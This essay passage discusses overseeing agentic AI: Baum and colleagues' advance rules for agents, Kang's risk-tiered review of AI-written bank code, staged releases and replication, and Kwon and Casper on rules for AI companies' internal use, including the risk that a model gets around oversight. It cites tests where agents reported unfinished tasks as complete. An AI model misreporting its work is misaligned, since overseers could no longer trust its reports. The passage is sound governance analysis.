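| Colorado's records | Which version made the decision and perhaps what changed | After someone suspects a problem | Lender, developer or attorney general |

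### Rules set before the agent starts

All of these duties concern the scoring system rather than the agent that rewrote the lender's program. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes overseeing agents themselves, with people setting rules before the agent acts, specifying when it must stop and ask, and inspecting the results afterwards.

One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full calendar, but over a week it disproportionately turns away students who need supervision. The research leader would object to this pattern but couldn't see it in any single refusal. Having to approve every message would do little to help them notice it and would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

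Baum and colleagues therefore want the research leader to write down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, considerations it should weigh (such as a commitment to students), and conditions for handing a matter back to a person. The research leader later checks the agent's record for patterns and revises the rules. These checks are supposed to reveal what the first draft left out, so the draft doesn't have to be perfect.

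An engineer at the lender could tell the coding agent to tidy the program, leave the scoring system alone, and stop if the new program's output differs from the old one's for any past application. The last condition would catch the zeros even if nobody had thought about blank job histories, whereas a list of fields to protect would work only if the engineer had remembered to include the right one.

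Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. The article requires effective oversight, and in their view reacting to an agent's actions is not effective enough on its own when the agent performs dozens of them an hour. They match parts of their proposal to the abilities that an overseer must have:

- records that people can check against the rules help them monitor the agent and detect anomalies;
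- rules that give reasons help them interpret what it does;
- revisable rules, tripwires and handovers help them override or stop it.

This is a reasonable reading, partly because Article 14 ties oversight to a system's autonomy. It also keeps the power to intervene, since the handover conditions determine when a person steps in. But it covers only high-risk agents, so it gives the lender no duty to oversee its coding agent this way. It is also unclear who would owe the duty, because writing the rules looks like a task for the deployer, but Article 14 binds the provider. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing such rules could modify the system enough to make the deployer a provider.

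Baum and colleagues also worry that written rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control, making people appear to be in charge even when they aren't. An engineer might copy the same instructions into every task and sign off the monthly inspection without reading anything. They say their requirements make such empty compliance easier to recognise but don't prevent it.

Baum and colleagues conclude that a company should postpone high-risk uses if people can't express the rules properly, read the agent's record or revise the rules quickly, and they think current agents probably fall short of these conditions. They cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't, which is a serious problem for anyone whose inspection relies on the agent's reports. Their proposal is philosophical and includes no experiment. It also covers one person supervising agents,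 and they say that extending it to institutions, such as a bank, would take further work.

### Grading review by risk

A company with too many changes to review could concentrate on the ones that matter most. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a way to do this for AI-written code in regulated industries by sorting each coding task by four features: whether it affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, how directly it affects customers, whether the company can undo it, and how sensitive the data are. Kang's main test case is the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, which requires human oversight of credit approval.

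| Tier | What people do | Kang's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve the release | Changing a credit approval threshold |
| 2 | Approve the release after the agent has written and tested the code | Updating the transfer screen in a banking app |
| 3 | Step in only if monitoring shows a problem | Adding a field to an internal log |

Tier 1 could have helped the lender, because a reviewer who read "fill in empty fields" in the agent's plan could have asked what the agent would fill them with. But someone would first have had to recognise that the program affects credit decisions, even though it only turns forms into a table.

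If nobody did, Kang's procedure would treat the lender's program as one that affects customers indirectly and handles personal data, and would assign it to Tier 2 at once. It would stop before a later step that moves code to Tier 1 if it is directly connected to a function such as credit approval, as this program is. It would also stop before the safeguard that sends uncertain cases to Tier 1. Putting both checks first would solve this but would mean more Tier 1 reviews.

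The rule for relaxing oversight is also weak against latent flaws. A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 releases in a row without a problem, if reviewers rejected fewer than 5% and compliance staff agree. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of merged AI-written pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. At that rate, a run of 20 would be free of such fixes

0.9632²⁰ ≈ 47%

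of the time, and a flaw that nobody has noticed counts as no problem at all. Reviewers who approve everything would also keep the rejection rate low, so automation bias could become a reason for less review. Kang does suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, which might expose this.

Kang estimates that graded review would preserve 84–97% of the speed that coding agents offer. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than a trial, and it doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers would catch.

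### Releasing, undoing and repeating

Engineers have their own ways to limit damage from flaws they haven't found. In a staged release, a team uses the new version for a small share of real cases before extending it to the rest. If the lender sent 5% of applications through the new program, about 20 of them a month would lack a job history, and the program would wrongly refuse two people a month instead of 40.

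The smaller share also makes the flaw harder to detect. Refusals in the group of 20 would rise from four to six, but chance alone typically moves that number by 1.8. The lender would need 20 months to collect 400 cases. A staged release is therefore good at catching flaws that crash a program, but it mainly limits the harm from flaws that don't.

The lender could instead run both versions on every live application and use only the old one's results. The 400 monthly differences would then appear before the new version could wrongly refuse anyone. Parallel running can also catch flaws that rarer inputs trigger. If one applicant in 10,000 left the job history blank, a one-month run would miss the flaw about 37% of the time, and a three-month run about 5% of the time. The longer run would mean waiting three months for the tidier program.

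Rollback, which means restoring the previous version, can protect the next applicant within minutes, before anyone understands the cause of the flaw. Rollback is much easier in the first week than in the seventh month, when other changes may depend on the new program. It doesn't correct decisions the lender has already made.

Independent tests ensure that an agent's work isn't checked only by the agent itself. Kang applies the same idea by not letting an agent approve the release of its own code.

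The counterpart in research is replication, which means repeating an experiment to see whether the result holds. For an agent that runs 20 experiments on a useless change, the chance of at least one false success was 64%. If a second agent or a person repeats the winning experiment on new data, a useless change has only a 5% chance of passing again, so the chance that it survives both stages is

0.64 × 0.05 = 3.2%.

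Replication is valuable when the logs are incomplete, because the person who orders the repeat doesn't have to know about the other 19 runs. However, a small but real improvement may fail the second time, and a repeat won't reveal a mistake common to both experiments. For example, a model that relies on the date of the first reminder letter will pass every repeat on past borrowers.

### Rules for AI companies' own research

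AI companies use their most capable models for their own research, often before releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how rules for these companies treated this internal use as of January 2026.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments before using a model "extensively internally" and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

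Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must also update their risk reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains access to new tools.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps. The scope is unclear, because SB 53 doesn't define "extensively" and the AI Act's line between exempt research and internal use is untested. Assessments can also go out of date, because staff may retrain or reconnect an internal model every day and the company decides which changes are material. Many small changes could also add up to a large one without prompting a new assessment.

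Regulators still lack information. California receives summaries rather than the underlying test data, and the EU's detailed model reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. Outside users can't complain about a model they have never seen, so regulators depend heavily on what the company tells them. Whistleblowers, some of whom SB 53 protects, can help only if they recognise the problem.

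These rules are meant to prevent catastrophes, not research errors. According to Kwon and Casper, neither set of rules requires a company to keep its failed runs or repeat an important experiment. A misplaced penalty like the one in Google's small training run would probably not appear in a quarterly summary unless someone had already linked it to a much larger danger.

### Paperwork, blind spots and redress

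A company can meet many process-level duties on paper without learning anything about its system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for companies preparing for the Act, warns that teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Many medium-sized firms also have a record-keeping policy but can't show that it covers their AI systems. A lender could have a monitoring plan, a changelog and signed reports, and still never count how many people without a job history it refuses.

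Individual review can become an empty routine too, as when an officer confirms forty recommendations in ten minutes. In both cases, it helps to demand a result instead of a description. For example, a regulator could ask the lender how many applicants without a job history it refused in each of the past twelve months. The lender would have to count them, and the regulator could check the answer against the lender's records. If the regulator asked only whether the lender monitors outcomes, the lender could answer by sending its plan.

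Monitoring also finds only what somebody chose to measure. No chart over time would show the hidden penalty for part-time workers. To find it, the lender would have to compare part-time workers with otherwise similar full-time workers, which it might never think to do.

Reviews of single decisions can supply such ideas. In the case-by-case example, loan officers reviewed two applicants with false zeros each month. If they recorded why they overrode each refusal, and an analyst investigated any reason that came up twice, the lender could trace the flaw in the first month instead of the seventh. This would take little extra work, but neither Article 14 nor Colorado's act requires the reviewer to pass the reason on.

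The objection about redress is harder to answer. An analyst who sees 120 refusals instead of the expected 80 knows that about 40 are probably wrong, but not which ones. A wrongly refused applicant can get her loan only if someone reviews her case. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's rules owes an explanation to the people the agent harms, even when nobody was at fault, but they treat compensation as a separate matter. The need to correct individual decisions is a strong reason to keep the right to human review even where monitoring works well.

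Once an engineer has repaired the program, though, the lender can run old applications through it again. After seven months there would be 70,000 of them, including 2,800 without a job history. Rerunning them would identify the 280 people whose result had changed, only 14 of whom had received a review, and the lender could write to all 280. It would need the original forms and a record of which version had processed each one, so Colorado's version identifiers would help. Neither Colorado's act nor the AI Act's monitoring rules expressly require the lender to do this, and for some applicants the loan would come too late.
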